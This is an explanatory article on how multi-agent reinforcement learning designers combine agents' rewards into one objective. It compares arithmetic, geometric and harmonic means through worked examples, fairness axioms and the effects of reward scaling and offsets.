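# Combining agents' rewards into a shared objective: arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

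## What does it mean to combine agents' rewards, and what are the three means?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in an environment they share. Each program is an agent. At every step it receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which scores what just happened. An agent's policy is the rule that takes it from observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. One run from start to finish is an episode. The total reward that one agent collects over an episode is its return. Designers usually discount it, so that a reward arriving t steps into the episode counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ slightly below 1:

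return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) describe in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All agents act at once, the environment moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent's return therefore depends on every agent's policy. For example, an agent can play sensibly and still score nothing because another agent reached the reward first.

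The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) has a running example in which robots move around a grid and collect items. Each robot and each item has a skill level, and a group of robots can lift an item only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the item's. The designer must first choose how to reward the robots. One option is to reward only those that helped lift an item, which gives each robot a motive to grab items before the others do, although it still needs help with items above its own level. Another is to give every robot +1 whenever any robot collects an item. This is called a team reward, meaning that every agent in the group receives the same reward.

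A team reward removes the motive to race, but an idle robot receives the same reward as the busy ones, so it has to learn from a number that mostly reflects other robots' work. Working out who contributed what is called credit assignment. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) points out that individual rewards do not remove this problem, because one agent's reward may be largely the result of another agent's actions. The paper also notes that individual rewards are more general, since any team reward can be written as a set of equal individual rewards, but many sets of individual rewards cannot be expressed as a team reward. Team rewards are still common, partly because, according to the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a separate reward for each agent can be hard to write down in tasks where one reward for the whole group is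 trivial.

### Why a designer needs an aggregation rule

"Maximise the return" is a complete instruction for a single agent, but not for several agents with separate returns. In the game of Chicken, which Albrecht and colleagues use as an illustration, two agents can have expected returns of (7, 2), (6, 6) or (2, 7), among others. Moving between any two of these outcomes makes one agent worse off. Economists call such outcomes Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Pareto's criterion rules out wasteful outcomes, but it can't be used to choose among these three.

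Training maximises a single number, so the agents' separate scores must be combined into one. The formula that combines them is the aggregation rule, which economists call a social welfare function. In the general form that Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson gave it, this is any mapping from a list of individual utilities to a single value. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies this framework to groups of artificial agents and repeats the economists' warning that choosing a specific formula requires "value judgments". *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses almost the same definition for learning, with expected returns in place of utilities.

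When a designer builds a common payoff for cooperative agents out of separate scores, choosing how to combine the scores is a normative judgment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that the normative question vanishes when there is only one agent, and that in a game with a common payoff the usual criteria all agree, so the objective is unambiguous. That is correct about the game once the common payoff exists, but the designer has already made the judgment by then.

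Agents' rewards are usually combined by summing or averaging them. Zhang and colleagues describe a cooperative setting in which agents have different rewards and the goal is to maximise the team average. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* uses "fully cooperative" to mean that every agent tries to maximise the sum of all the individual rewards. EPyMARL, an open-source library for training such agents, merges individual rewards into a common one by default. Its release notes, *EPyMARL 2.0*, list two options, "sum", which is the default, and "mean". For a fixed number of agents, both rank all outcomes identically. A researcher who keeps the default has therefore adopted a particular social welfare function, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

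### The three means

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the scores of n agents, and suppose for now that all of them are positive.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. Add the scores and divide by their number:

A = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

For the geometric mean, multiply the scores and take the n-th root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

For the harmonic mean, divide n by the sum of the reciprocals:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

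The harmonic mean is the least familiar of the three. Someone who drives out at 30 km/h and back over the same road at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, which is the harmonic mean of the two speeds. The arithmetic mean, 45 km/h, is too high because the slower leg takes more time.

Maximising the arithmetic mean, or equivalently the sum, is called the utilitarian objective. The geometric mean is called Nash welfare, after John Nash, whose solution to the two-person bargaining problem maximises a product. The product, its n-th root and the sum of the logarithms all rank outcomes in the same order, so authors use them interchangeably. Network engineers call the logarithmic version proportional fairness, and Albrecht and colleagues call the product simply "fairness". The harmonic mean has no comparably established name as a social goal.

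That family is the power mean with exponent p:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, since it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the value approaches the geometric mean. Pushing p towards plus infinity gives the maximum, the score of the best-off agent. Pushing it towards minus infinity gives the minimum, the score of the worst-off, which economists call egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, build their learning method around this family. (They print the factor 1/n outside the root. For any fixed p other than 0 that leaves the ranking of outcomes alone, but the limit at p = 0 comes out as the geometric mean only with 1/n inside.)

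For positive scores the family has a fixed order:

minimum ≤ H ≤ G ≤ A ≤ maximum

All five are equal when every agent has the same score, and otherwise every inequality is strict. For two agents with scores a and b, the inequalities between the means follow from the fact that (√a − √b)² cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab), so the arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean. Applying the same inequality to 1/a and 1/b and taking reciprocals shows that the geometric mean is at least the harmonic mean. Both results hold for any number of agents.

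In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the reward pairs (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all add up to 6, so their arithmetic mean is 3. Their products are 5, 8 and 9, so their geometric means are 2.24, 2.83 and 3. Their harmonic means are 1.67, 2.67 and 3. When the total is fixed, the geometric and harmonic means are highest for an even split, while the arithmetic mean stays the same. In real choices, a more even split usually comes with a different total.

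### One example in full

Suppose training can steer three agents to any of three outcomes. In A, two agents score 18 and the third scores 0. In B, two score 12 and the third scores 2. In C, each scores 5. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal, since moving from any one to another lowers at least one agent's score.

| Outcome | Scores | Maximum | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
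| A | 18, 18, 0 | **18** | **12** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12, 12, 2 | 12 | 8.67 | **6.60** | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | **5** |

The arithmetic column is 36/3, 26/3 and 15/3. For the geometric column, A's product is 18 × 18 × 0 = 0, so its mean is 0. B's product is 12 × 12 × 2 = 288, which has a cube root of 6.60, and C's is 125, which has a cube root of 5. For the harmonic column, B's reciprocals are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/2, which add up to 2/3, and 3 divided by 2/3 is 4.5. A's harmonic mean needs a convention because zero has no reciprocal. We set it to 0 because, as the third agent's score shrinks towards zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the mean shrinks towards zero.

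The arithmetic mean therefore selects A, the geometric mean selects B, and the harmonic mean selects C. The agents and the environment are the same in all three cases.

The three means belong to a continuous family, M_p. A scores highest when p is above about 0.48, B when p is between about −0.72 and 0.48, and C when p is lower. A designer who finds the geometric mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too strict could choose an exponent between them, though it would be hard to justify a specific value such as −0.6.

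The geometric mean rejects A only because the third agent gets exactly 0. If that agent got 1 instead, A's geometric mean would be 6.87, just above B's 6.60, and A would win. The harmonic mean of (18, 18, 1) is only 2.7, so C would still win under the harmonic mean. Some designers choose the geometric mean because it is zero whenever any agent's reward is zero. *GTAlign* (2025), which trains language-model assistants, scores a conversation by the geometric mean of a welfare figure for the user and one for the model. Its stated reason is that the total should be zero whenever either figure is.

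The totals in the example are 36, 26 and 15, so the more equal outcomes are much poorer. This is not always the case. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports results from Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Two learning methods produced nearly the same harvest but divided it very differently: one harvested 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65, and the other harvested 1,353 with a Nash welfare of 270.

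### Beneficiaries and contributors

So far a "score" has been just a number attached to an agent. Which rule is right depends on what the number stands for.

Fan and colleagues open with a logistics company that trains a system to maximise completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but the system learns to favour regions that are easy to serve, and complaints arrive from places where the service has become much worse. In this example, the scores belong to the customers, and there is only one learning agent. Fan and colleagues note that an equally weighted arithmetic mean is higher when one customer scores 10 and another 0 than when both score 4. The customers are beneficiaries, meaning that each one's score matters for its own sake, and extra deliveries to one customer do not compensate another who gets none.

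In a worked example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents clear a warehouse. Working alone, agents 1 and 2 would each move 10 pallets and agent 3 would move 4. Agents 1 and 2 together move 26, either of them paired with agent 3 moves 16, and all three move 36. The Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result, credits each agent with the average of what it adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Agent 3 adds 4 pallets if it joins first, 6 if it joins second and 10 if it joins last, an average of 6.67. Agents 1 and 2 are credited with 14.67 each.

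Those credits are unequal, but nobody has grounds to complain, because the agents are contributors, and a contributor's score matters only for what it adds to the task. The warehouse owner wants 36 pallets moved. Agent 3's credit of 6.67 helps show who did what, which might help the owner decide which robot to retrain, but it would be strange to want to raise that credit if doing so lowered the total.

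The choice among A, B and C depends on the same distinction. If the numbers are deliveries of medicine to three towns, A leaves one town with none, and there is a serious argument for B or even C. If they are pallets moved by three robots, A clears 36 and C clears only 15. The idle robot in A isn't harmed, so choosing C would give up more than half the work for a fairness that benefits no one.

Real systems can be hard to classify because one agent may be both a contributor and a beneficiary. A self-driving car in a managed fleet contributes to the flow of traffic, but it also carries a passenger who is affected by delays. The designer can't tell these roles apart from the reward numbers alone, and has to ask whose interests, if anyone's, each score represents. Economists developed social welfare functions for people, all of whom have a stake in the result, so a designer who borrows the geometric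 or harmonic mean from them is treating the agents as beneficiaries. Summing rewards, as EPyMARL does by default, is the natural choice for a team of contributors whose output adds up, but it needs a separate justification when a score represents someone's interests.

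## Why do the geometric and harmonic means protect a member who scores near zero?

If the agents are beneficiaries, the designer needs to know how much priority each rule gives to a badly-off agent. The weight a rule puts on an agent is the increase in the power mean divided by a tiny increase in that agent's score, with all other scores held fixed.

To find this weight, write the power mean without its outer root:

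M^p = (x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n

Now differentiate both sides with respect to agent i's score. The left side becomes p × M^(p−1) times the weight we are looking for, and the right side becomes p × x_i^(p−1) / n. Cancelling p and rearranging gives

weight on agent i = (1/n) × (M / x_i)^(1−p)

At p = 0, differentiating the logarithm of the geometric mean gives the same formula, with weight M / (n × x_i).

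An agent whose score equals the mean has a weight of 1/n. Under the arithmetic mean, the exponent 1 − p is zero, so every agent has that weight regardless of score. An agent at half the mean has a weight of 2/n under the geometric mean and 4/n under the harmonic mean.

### Exchange rates between agents

Dividing agent i's weight by agent j's gives the rate at which the rule trades one agent's gains against another's:

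exchange rate = (x_j / x_i)^(1−p)

If two agents score 9 and 1, a small gain for the weaker agent raises the arithmetic mean as much as an equal gain for the stronger agent. The weaker agent's gain raises the geometric mean 9 times as much as the stronger agent's, and the harmonic mean 81 times as much.

These rates hold for small changes, but whole-unit changes can behave differently. Raising the weaker agent's score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and the stronger agent would have to gain exactly 9 units, from 9 to 18, to match that. Under the harmonic mean, the stronger agent cannot match it at all. The scores (9, 2) have a harmonic mean of 3.27, but while the weaker agent stays at 1, the harmonic mean stays below 2 however high the stronger agent scores.

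Network engineers call the same family alpha-fairness, with alpha = 1 − p. Alpha is therefore the exponent in the exchange rate: 0 for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric, 2 for the harmonic, and infinity for the minimum. A user with data rate x contributes x^(1−alpha) / (1 − alpha), or log x when alpha is 1, and the network maximises the sum. A file of fixed size takes a time proportional to 1/x to arrive, so maximising the harmonic mean of the data rates minimises the total waiting time for files of equal size. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses a close relative, (x^p − 1) / p, to study which voting rules give the highest average welfare. This transform approaches log x as p approaches 0, and it turns the power mean into an ordinary average of transformed scores.

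An example from the chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* in the economist Hervé Moulin's *Fair division and collective welfare* (2003) shows how the exchange rates affect a choice. Jones and Smith need two goods in different proportions, and the supplies are such that each unit of benefit for Smith reduces Jones's benefit by 2. If Smith gets nothing, Jones gets 24. The arithmetic mean weights both people's units equally, so it is highest at (24, 0), where Jones's benefit is listed first. The geometric mean's exchange rate is the ratio of Jones's benefit to Smith's, so this mean is highest where the ratio is 2, at (12, 6). The harmonic mean's exchange rate is the square of that ratio, so this mean is highest where Jones has √2 times as much as Smith, at about (9.9, 7.0). The minimum is highest at (8, 8).

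For any exponent below 1, Smith ends up with a score above zero. As his score approaches zero, the loss to other members that one more point for him can offset grows without limit. If giving him that point takes a fixed amount from the others, the trade therefore becomes worthwhile once his score is low enough. The exponent affects only how much he gets.

### What happens at zero

Two separate properties protect a member who scores near zero, and the geometric and harmonic means have them to different degrees. In the table, the higher-scoring of two agents stays at 9 while the other's score falls.

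| Weaker agent's score | Its weight, geometric | Its weight, harmonic | Exchange rate, geometric | Exchange rate, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.96 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 2.00 | 900 | 810,000 |

As the weaker of two agents' scores approaches zero, the geometric mean's slope in that score grows without limit, while the harmonic mean's slope levels off at 2, or at n with n agents. It levels off because a very small score has a huge reciprocal, so the other reciprocals add little to the sum and the harmonic mean is approximately n times the smallest score.

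The harmonic mean is stricter than the geometric mean, despite its gentler slope in the weaker score, because its slope in the stronger score falls much faster, from 0.02 in the first row to about 0.0000025 in the last, and the exchange rate depends on both slopes. The slope also depends on how the designer writes the objective. The sum of logarithms has a slope of 1/x in each score, and the negative sum of reciprocals has a slope of 1/x², so the second slope has no ceiling even though the objective ranks outcomes exactly as the harmonic mean does. This matters for learning programs that follow the slope, because very steep slopes can make training unstable.

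A single zero also makes the geometric or harmonic mean zero, so an outcome that leaves one agent at 0 ranks below every outcome in which all agents get a positive reward.

A steep slope at zero doesn't guarantee this protection. At p = 1/2 the slope there is infinite, but a zero score no longer makes the whole mean zero. In the earlier choice between A (18, 18, 0) and B (12, 12, 2), A wins at p = 1/2, with a mean of 8.0 to B's 7.7. The infinite slope applies only to the very first gain above zero, whereas this choice is between 0 and 2, and giving the third agent those 2 units takes 12 from the other two. When benefits can be divided finely and traded off at a fixed rate, as with Jones and Smith, any exponent below 1 keeps everyone above zero. When the options are discrete, only an exponent of 0 or less does so reliably.

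If any agent scores zero, the geometric and harmonic means are both zero, so they cannot rank outcomes by how the other agents do. Suppose three agents score (18, 0, 0) and training improves this to (18, 5, 0). One agent has gained 5 and nobody has lost anything, but both means are still 0, so an objective based on either gives no reason to prefer the second outcome. Both means also give (18, 18, 0) the same value as (0, 0, 0).

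Sometimes every available option contains a zero. In another of Moulin's examples, five people share an office and someone has to choose one of six music programmes. No programme pleases both listener 1 and listener 5, and each of these two scores 0 when displeased. All six options therefore tie at zero under both means. The arithmetic mean still picks a winner, a programme that pleases listener 1 and one other person, because listener 1 scores 10 for it. The total is 18. (Moulin prints 16, which leaves out the 1 that each of two displeased colleagues still gets.)

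Economists break such ties with a rule called leximin, which compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. In the office it selects a programme that pleases listeners 2, 3 and 5, with scores of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 6 in ascending order. Leximin also ranks (18, 5, 0) above (18, 0, 0). For positive scores, the power-mean ranking becomes leximin as p falls towards minus infinity, so leximin refines the minimum. A designer who wants to keep the geometric mean could similarly count the agents above zero first, and compare products only between outcomes with equal counts. The drawback is a jump in the ranking, since an agent's move from 0 to 0.001 then outweighs any gain to the others.

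### How much can the others' gains make up for?

The geometric and harmonic means behave differently when the lowest score is just above zero. If one agent scores 0.01, the geometric mean can still be arbitrarily high if the others score high enough, but the harmonic mean cannot exceed n times the lowest score, where n is the number of agents. With three agents, one of whom scores 1, the harmonic mean therefore cannot exceed 3, whereas an equal split of (5, 5, 5) would give 5. Any power mean with a negative exponent p has a similar limit of n^(−1/p) times the lowest score, which approaches the lowest score as p becomes more negative.

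Heitzig and Potham (2026) want such a ceiling. Their theoretical paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designs an objective for an AI system that should preserve people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals. They measure power in bits. Someone who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so two reachable goals give one bit and one gives zero. One of their requirements is that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who started out equally powerful.

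The derived formula gives each person a penalty of 2^(−ξb), where b is that person's bits and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that the designer sets. Since 2^b is, in effect, the number of goals within that person's reach, the formula ranks outcomes by a power mean of those numbers with p = −ξ.

Heitzig and Potham then prove a limit on when other people's gains can compensate for one person losing their last bit of power. Suppose one person drops from two reachable goals to one, while k others, who also started with two, gain. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others is large enough to compensate. This is because the loss raises the total penalty by 1 − 2^(−ξ), and the k others can remove at most k × 2^(−ξ) between them, even if their power becomes infinite. With ξ = 1, the harmonic case, one other person's gains can never compensate, but two people's can. With ξ = 5, even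 31 people's gains cannot. Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of inequality aversion might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

### The principles that lead to this family

Many formulas favour the worst-off, but economists keep returning to power means because they can be derived from a short list of principles. Moulin gives this derivation, and dropping each principle in turn shows what it contributes.

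The Pareto principle requires that if one agent's score rises and no other score changes, the total must rise. Without it, a designer could cap every score at 10 before adding them up. This would favor low scorers, but (50, 10) and (10, 10) would count as equally good. The minimum also violates the principle, since it ignores gains to everyone but the worst-off. The geometric and harmonic means satisfy it only while all scores are positive. For example, both means stay at zero when the scores change from (18, 0, 0) to (18, 5, 0).

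Anonymity requires that swapping two agents' scores leaves the total unchanged. This excludes rules such as 2x₁ + x₂, which favour the first agent only because of its label. Whether anonymity treats people equally depends on what the designer counts as an agent. If a traffic simulation counts each vehicle as one agent, a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one, so each person on the bus gets one-fortieth the weight of the person in the car.

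A third principle is indifference to unconcerned agents. If an agent's score is the same under both options, its level should not affect the choice between them. Moulin argues that without this principle, someone would have to settle whose scores count before making any decision, since a bystander with nothing at stake could change the result. By the Debreu-Gorman theorem, if there are three or more agents and the ranking has no jumps, the principle implies that the rule can be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each agent. Adding anonymity makes the function g the same for everyone, so the sum becomes g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ).

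Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, moving reward from a better-off agent to a worse-off one must not lower the objective, provided their total stays the same and the gap between them narrows. A sum of squares violates this principle because (3, 3) scores 18 and (6, 0) scores 36. When the objective is a sum of a function g of each agent's reward, the principle requires that the slope of g never increase, which rules out every exponent above 1 in the power family. The arithmetic mean is still allowed because such transfers leave it unchanged. Fan and colleagues use a stricter version in which the transfer must raise the objective, so only exponents below 1 remain.

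Whether a mean satisfies this principle depends on the unit of measurement. Heitzig and Potham apply the strict version to transfers of bits. Moving a bit from one person to another keeps the total number of bits fixed, and therefore also the product of the numbers of reachable goals. The geometric mean of those numbers doesn't change, so it fails the strict test on this scale, and only means with negative exponents pass.

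These four principles alone don't produce the power means. The sum of log(1 + x) satisfies all four, but it gives only limited protection to an agent at zero. A small gain for an agent scoring 0 counts only 10 times as much as the same gain for an agent scoring 9. The unlimited weight comes from a fifth requirement, that multiplying every score by the same positive number must not change the ranking.

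Under the common-scale requirement, the exchange rate between two agents can depend only on the ratio of their scores. Suppose that at a ratio of 3 to 1, a unit for the weaker agent is worth k units for the stronger, with k above 1. A ratio of 9 to 1 consists of two such steps, from 9 to 3 and from 3 to 1, so the rate there must be k². At 27 to 1 it is k³. The rate therefore grows without limit as the weaker score shrinks, and the only rules left are the power means. A designer who accepts the case for fairness but finds unlimited priority excessive can consistently hold both views by giving up the common-scale requirement.

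None of this determines which value of p to use. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, arrive at the geometric mean by adding a reference point, called the origin, which they assume is one of the worst states for every individual in society. Under that assumption, they prove that only the Nash welfare function meets all of their criteria of rationality. The origin also explains why one zero should be so damaging. If zero means that someone is in one of the worst states possible, then arguably no gain to the others can make up for it. This argument does not apply in a game where zero means that an agent picked no apples this episode, even though the arithmetic is the same.

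Moulin thinks the choice of objective depends on what the scores measure, and shows this with people who share a radio. Each person likes one station, and their score is the fraction of time it plays. In a version with nine fans of one station and one fan of another, maximizing the arithmetic mean gives the first station all the time. Maximizing the geometric mean splits the time 90 to 10, in proportion to the fans, while the harmonic mean gives a 75 to 25 split and the minimum gives 50 to 50. Moulin finds the proportional split appealing for tastes in music. If the stations carry news from each listener's home town, so that the score reflects a need, he favours equal time. If the choice is instead which of several sinking boats to rescue, he asks who would hesitate to help the fullest, the choice that maximizes the arithmetic mean.

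### Weighting agents by rank

The generalised Gini rule instead protects weak agents by giving lower scores larger weights. The designer fixes positive, strictly decreasing weights that add up to 1. The rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies the lowest by the largest weight, the next by the second-largest, and so on, and adds the results. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses the rule to train systems that serve several users at once, and credits it to a 1981 paper by the economist John Weymark. Siddique and colleagues point out that it satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton.

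Under the Gini rule with two agents and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a unit for the weaker agent is worth 2 units for the stronger. This exchange rate is the same at scores of 9 and 8.9, 9 and 1, or 9 and 0.01, because it depends only on which agent is behind. Under a power mean with p below 1, the exchange rate also depends on the size of the gap, so it is close to 1 for nearly equal agents and very large for highly unequal ones. The Gini rule's exchange rate never exceeds the largest weight divided by the smallest, so the weakest agent never has unlimited priority.

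In return, the rule still rewards an improvement in one member's score when another member's score is zero. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from the lowest score to the highest, changing the scores from (18, 0, 0) to (18, 5, 0) raises the result from 3 to 4.67, while the geometric and harmonic means stay at zero.

The rule breaks the principle about unconcerned agents. Using the same three weights, suppose the first two agents can have either (2, 16) or (6, 9), while the third gets the same score in both cases. If the third agent has 0, the totals are 3.33 and 3.5, and the rule selects (6, 9). If the third agent has 20, the totals are 9.67 and 9.33, and the rule selects (2, 16). The third agent has nothing at stake, but its score changes the ranks of the other two and so the weights they receive. In a large system, how the rule treats two robots could depend on the score of a third robot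 in another building.

The Gini rule also cannot select some compromises. Suppose C (5, 5, 5) is added to A and B, and the lowest score has weight w. The totals for A, B and C are then 18 − 18w, 12 − 10w and 5. A has the highest total until w reaches 13/18, about 0.72, and C has the highest from then on. B never does, whatever weights the designer chooses. As long as the order of the agents stays the same, the rule is a weighted sum, and B lies slightly below the straight line between A and C, whereas the geometric mean can select B because its lines of equal value are curved.

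## What must be true of the scores before these means can be used?

The geometric and harmonic means protect an agent whose score is close to zero. This makes sense only if every score is positive and a score of zero is bad enough to justify the protection. Rewards in machine learning often meet neither condition.

A common way to train a program to leave a maze quickly is to give it −1 for every step, so a 12-step run has an undiscounted return of −12. The geometric mean is unsuitable for negative scores like these, because negative numbers have no real logarithm and their products mislead. Two agents at −3 have a product of 9, while two agents at 2 have a product of 4, so maximising the product would favour the pair with the lower scores. The harmonic mean is also unreliable when some scores are negative. For scores of 1 and −1.1 it is 22, far above either score, and if the weaker agent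 improves to −0.9, it drops to −18.

If all the scores are costs, a designer might drop the minus signs and minimise the geometric mean instead, but this reverses its protection against unequal outcomes. Costs of 1 and 9 have a product of 9, and costs of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, so the rule selects the first pair, which is less equal and has a higher total. Minimising the sum of squared costs would select the even pair.

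Even when the scores are positive, their zero point is often arbitrary. For a single agent in a task of fixed length, adding 5 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, usually makes the same predictions if 5 is added to every answer's score.

The utility theory behind Nash welfare also leaves the unit and zero of each person's utility undetermined. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derives a person's utility from their choices between prospects, including gambles such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. If a function u describes those choices, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b.

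### Changing the units

Suppose someone records the third agent's scores in a unit one-tenth the size, so that they become ten times as large. The earlier outcomes A, B and C then look like this:

| Outcome | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 18, 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12, 12, 20 | 14.67 | **14.23** | **13.85** |
| C | 5, 5, 50 | **20** | 10.77 | 7.14 |

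The arithmetic mean now selects C instead of A. The harmonic mean now selects B instead of C, because agents 1 and 2, with 5 each, have become the weakest agents in C. The geometric mean still selects B.

It would do so for any change of units. Multiply each agent's scores by its own positive number c_i:

G(c₁x₁, …, cₙxₙ) = (c₁ × … × cₙ)^(1/n) × G(x₁, …, xₙ)

The factor in front is the same for every outcome, so it can't affect which outcome has the highest mean.

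This property is called scale invariance. Fan and colleagues point out that, because of it, a designer who maximises Nash welfare does not have to tune the relative scales of different users' rewards.

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, assume that changing the unit of any agent's scores leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. They also assume that the ranking is continuous and that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher. They prove that for non-negative scores, the rule must be a product of powers, x₁^a₁ × … × xₙ^aₙ, with no negative exponents. If the rule must also treat all agents alike, the exponents are equal, and the rule ranks outcomes by the geometric mean of the scores. If scores can also be negative, the only possible rules are dictatorships, in which the ranking follows one agent's score.

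Scale invariance is an advantage only when nobody knows how to compare the agents' units. If the third agent's scores are ten times larger because its town actually receives ten times as much medicine, there is a good reason for the choice to change. The arithmetic mean switches to C, but the geometric mean stays at B.

### Moving the zero

Now return to the original scores and add 100 to each.

| Outcome | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
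|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118, 118, 100 | **112** | **111.67** | **111.32** |
| B | 112, 112, 102 | 108.67 | 108.56 | 108.46 |
| C | 105, 105, 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

All three means select A, the outcome that leaves the third agent with nothing. A large offset brings the ratio of any two scores close to 1, and the exchange rate with it. At A, under the geometric mean, a small gain for the third agent now counts only 1.18 times as much as the same gain for agent 1. Under the harmonic mean, it counts 1.39 times as much.

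Much smaller offsets can change the choice. The geometric mean switches from B to A at an offset of about 1.9. The harmonic mean switches from C to B at about 0.7 and from B to A at about 8.6.

A designer can add 100 to every return without noticing. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every return by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

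Offsets also affect whether agents cooperate. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, study two players who each maximise the logarithm of their own payoff plus w times the logarithm of the other's. The altruism weight w runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a fully shared objective). One of their games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation is stable if

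w ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

With T = 5, R = 3 and S very close to 0, almost any altruism is enough to prevent defection, because a defector would leave the other player with nearly nothing. If the designer adds 1 to every payoff, the altruism weight w must be at least 0.29. Adding 10 instead raises the threshold to 0.55, and larger offsets bring it towards 2/3, the weight the players would need if they used plain payoffs instead of logarithms.

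### Repairing the scores

The simplest repair is to add a small constant to each agent's expected return. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on training methods by the same four researchers, does this with a constant ν, set to 0.1 in all the fair runs. The researchers also design the networks that estimate returns so that the estimates are always positive. Neither step makes a return of −12 usable. The method assumes positive rewards, which the paper lists as a limitation because it narrows the range of environments where the method can be used.

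Adding a constant to the scores gives up unlimited priority for an agent at zero. With ν = 0.1, the slope of the logarithm at a score of zero is 10 instead of infinite. Adding a constant also gives up scale invariance, so whether the constant is small depends on the size of the scores. Adding 0.1 to the original scores changes none of the three means' choices. If the scores are first divided by 100, however, A becomes (0.18, 0.18, 0), and adding 0.1 has the same effect as adding 10 to the original scores, so all three means select A.

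A smaller constant ν preserves more of the protection but makes learning harder. Xu and colleagues guarantee that each update never worsens the objective if a penalty discourages large policy changes. Part of that penalty is proportional to ν^(p−2). For the geometric mean, reducing ν from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this part 100 times larger, so the guarantee applies only to much more cautious updates.

*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) shows how much the steep slope can slow learning when there is no constant. In the paper, a program repeatedly chooses among actions and receives noisy scores between 0 and 1 for N agents. Its regret is the total welfare it loses over T rounds compared with the best fixed strategy. Earlier algorithms that maximised the product had regret of about √T. For the geometric mean, Zhang and colleagues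 prove that regret must grow at about T^((N−1)/N) in the worst case. With ten agents, halving the average loss per round would then take about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many at the √T rate. The product and the geometric mean rank fixed outcomes identically, but they are different objectives for a learning program.

Another repair, used by Xu and colleagues in their paper on altruism, is to subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get under any combination of strategies. This removes an offset that all agents share. However, a player who gets that lowest payoff is left with exactly zero, which has no logarithm. Their analysis of the dilemmas assumes strictly positive payoffs.

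The bigger problem is that the worst case may be very unlikely. Suppose some combination of strategies could crash a vehicle and leave an agent at −100, but no trained agent would ever cause that crash. Subtracting −100 adds 100 to every score, so all three means select A again and the third agent loses its protection.

Designers can also normalise each agent's range, so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

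normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Across outcomes A, B and C, the scores of agents 1 and 2 range from 5 to 18, and those of agent 3 from 0 to 5. Rescaling each agent's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 0) for A, (0.54, 0.54, 0.4) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The arithmetic mean then selects A, while the geometric and harmonic means select B, the only outcome without a zero. After this rescaling, the units and offsets of the original scores don't affect the choice under any of the three means, even if they differ between agents.

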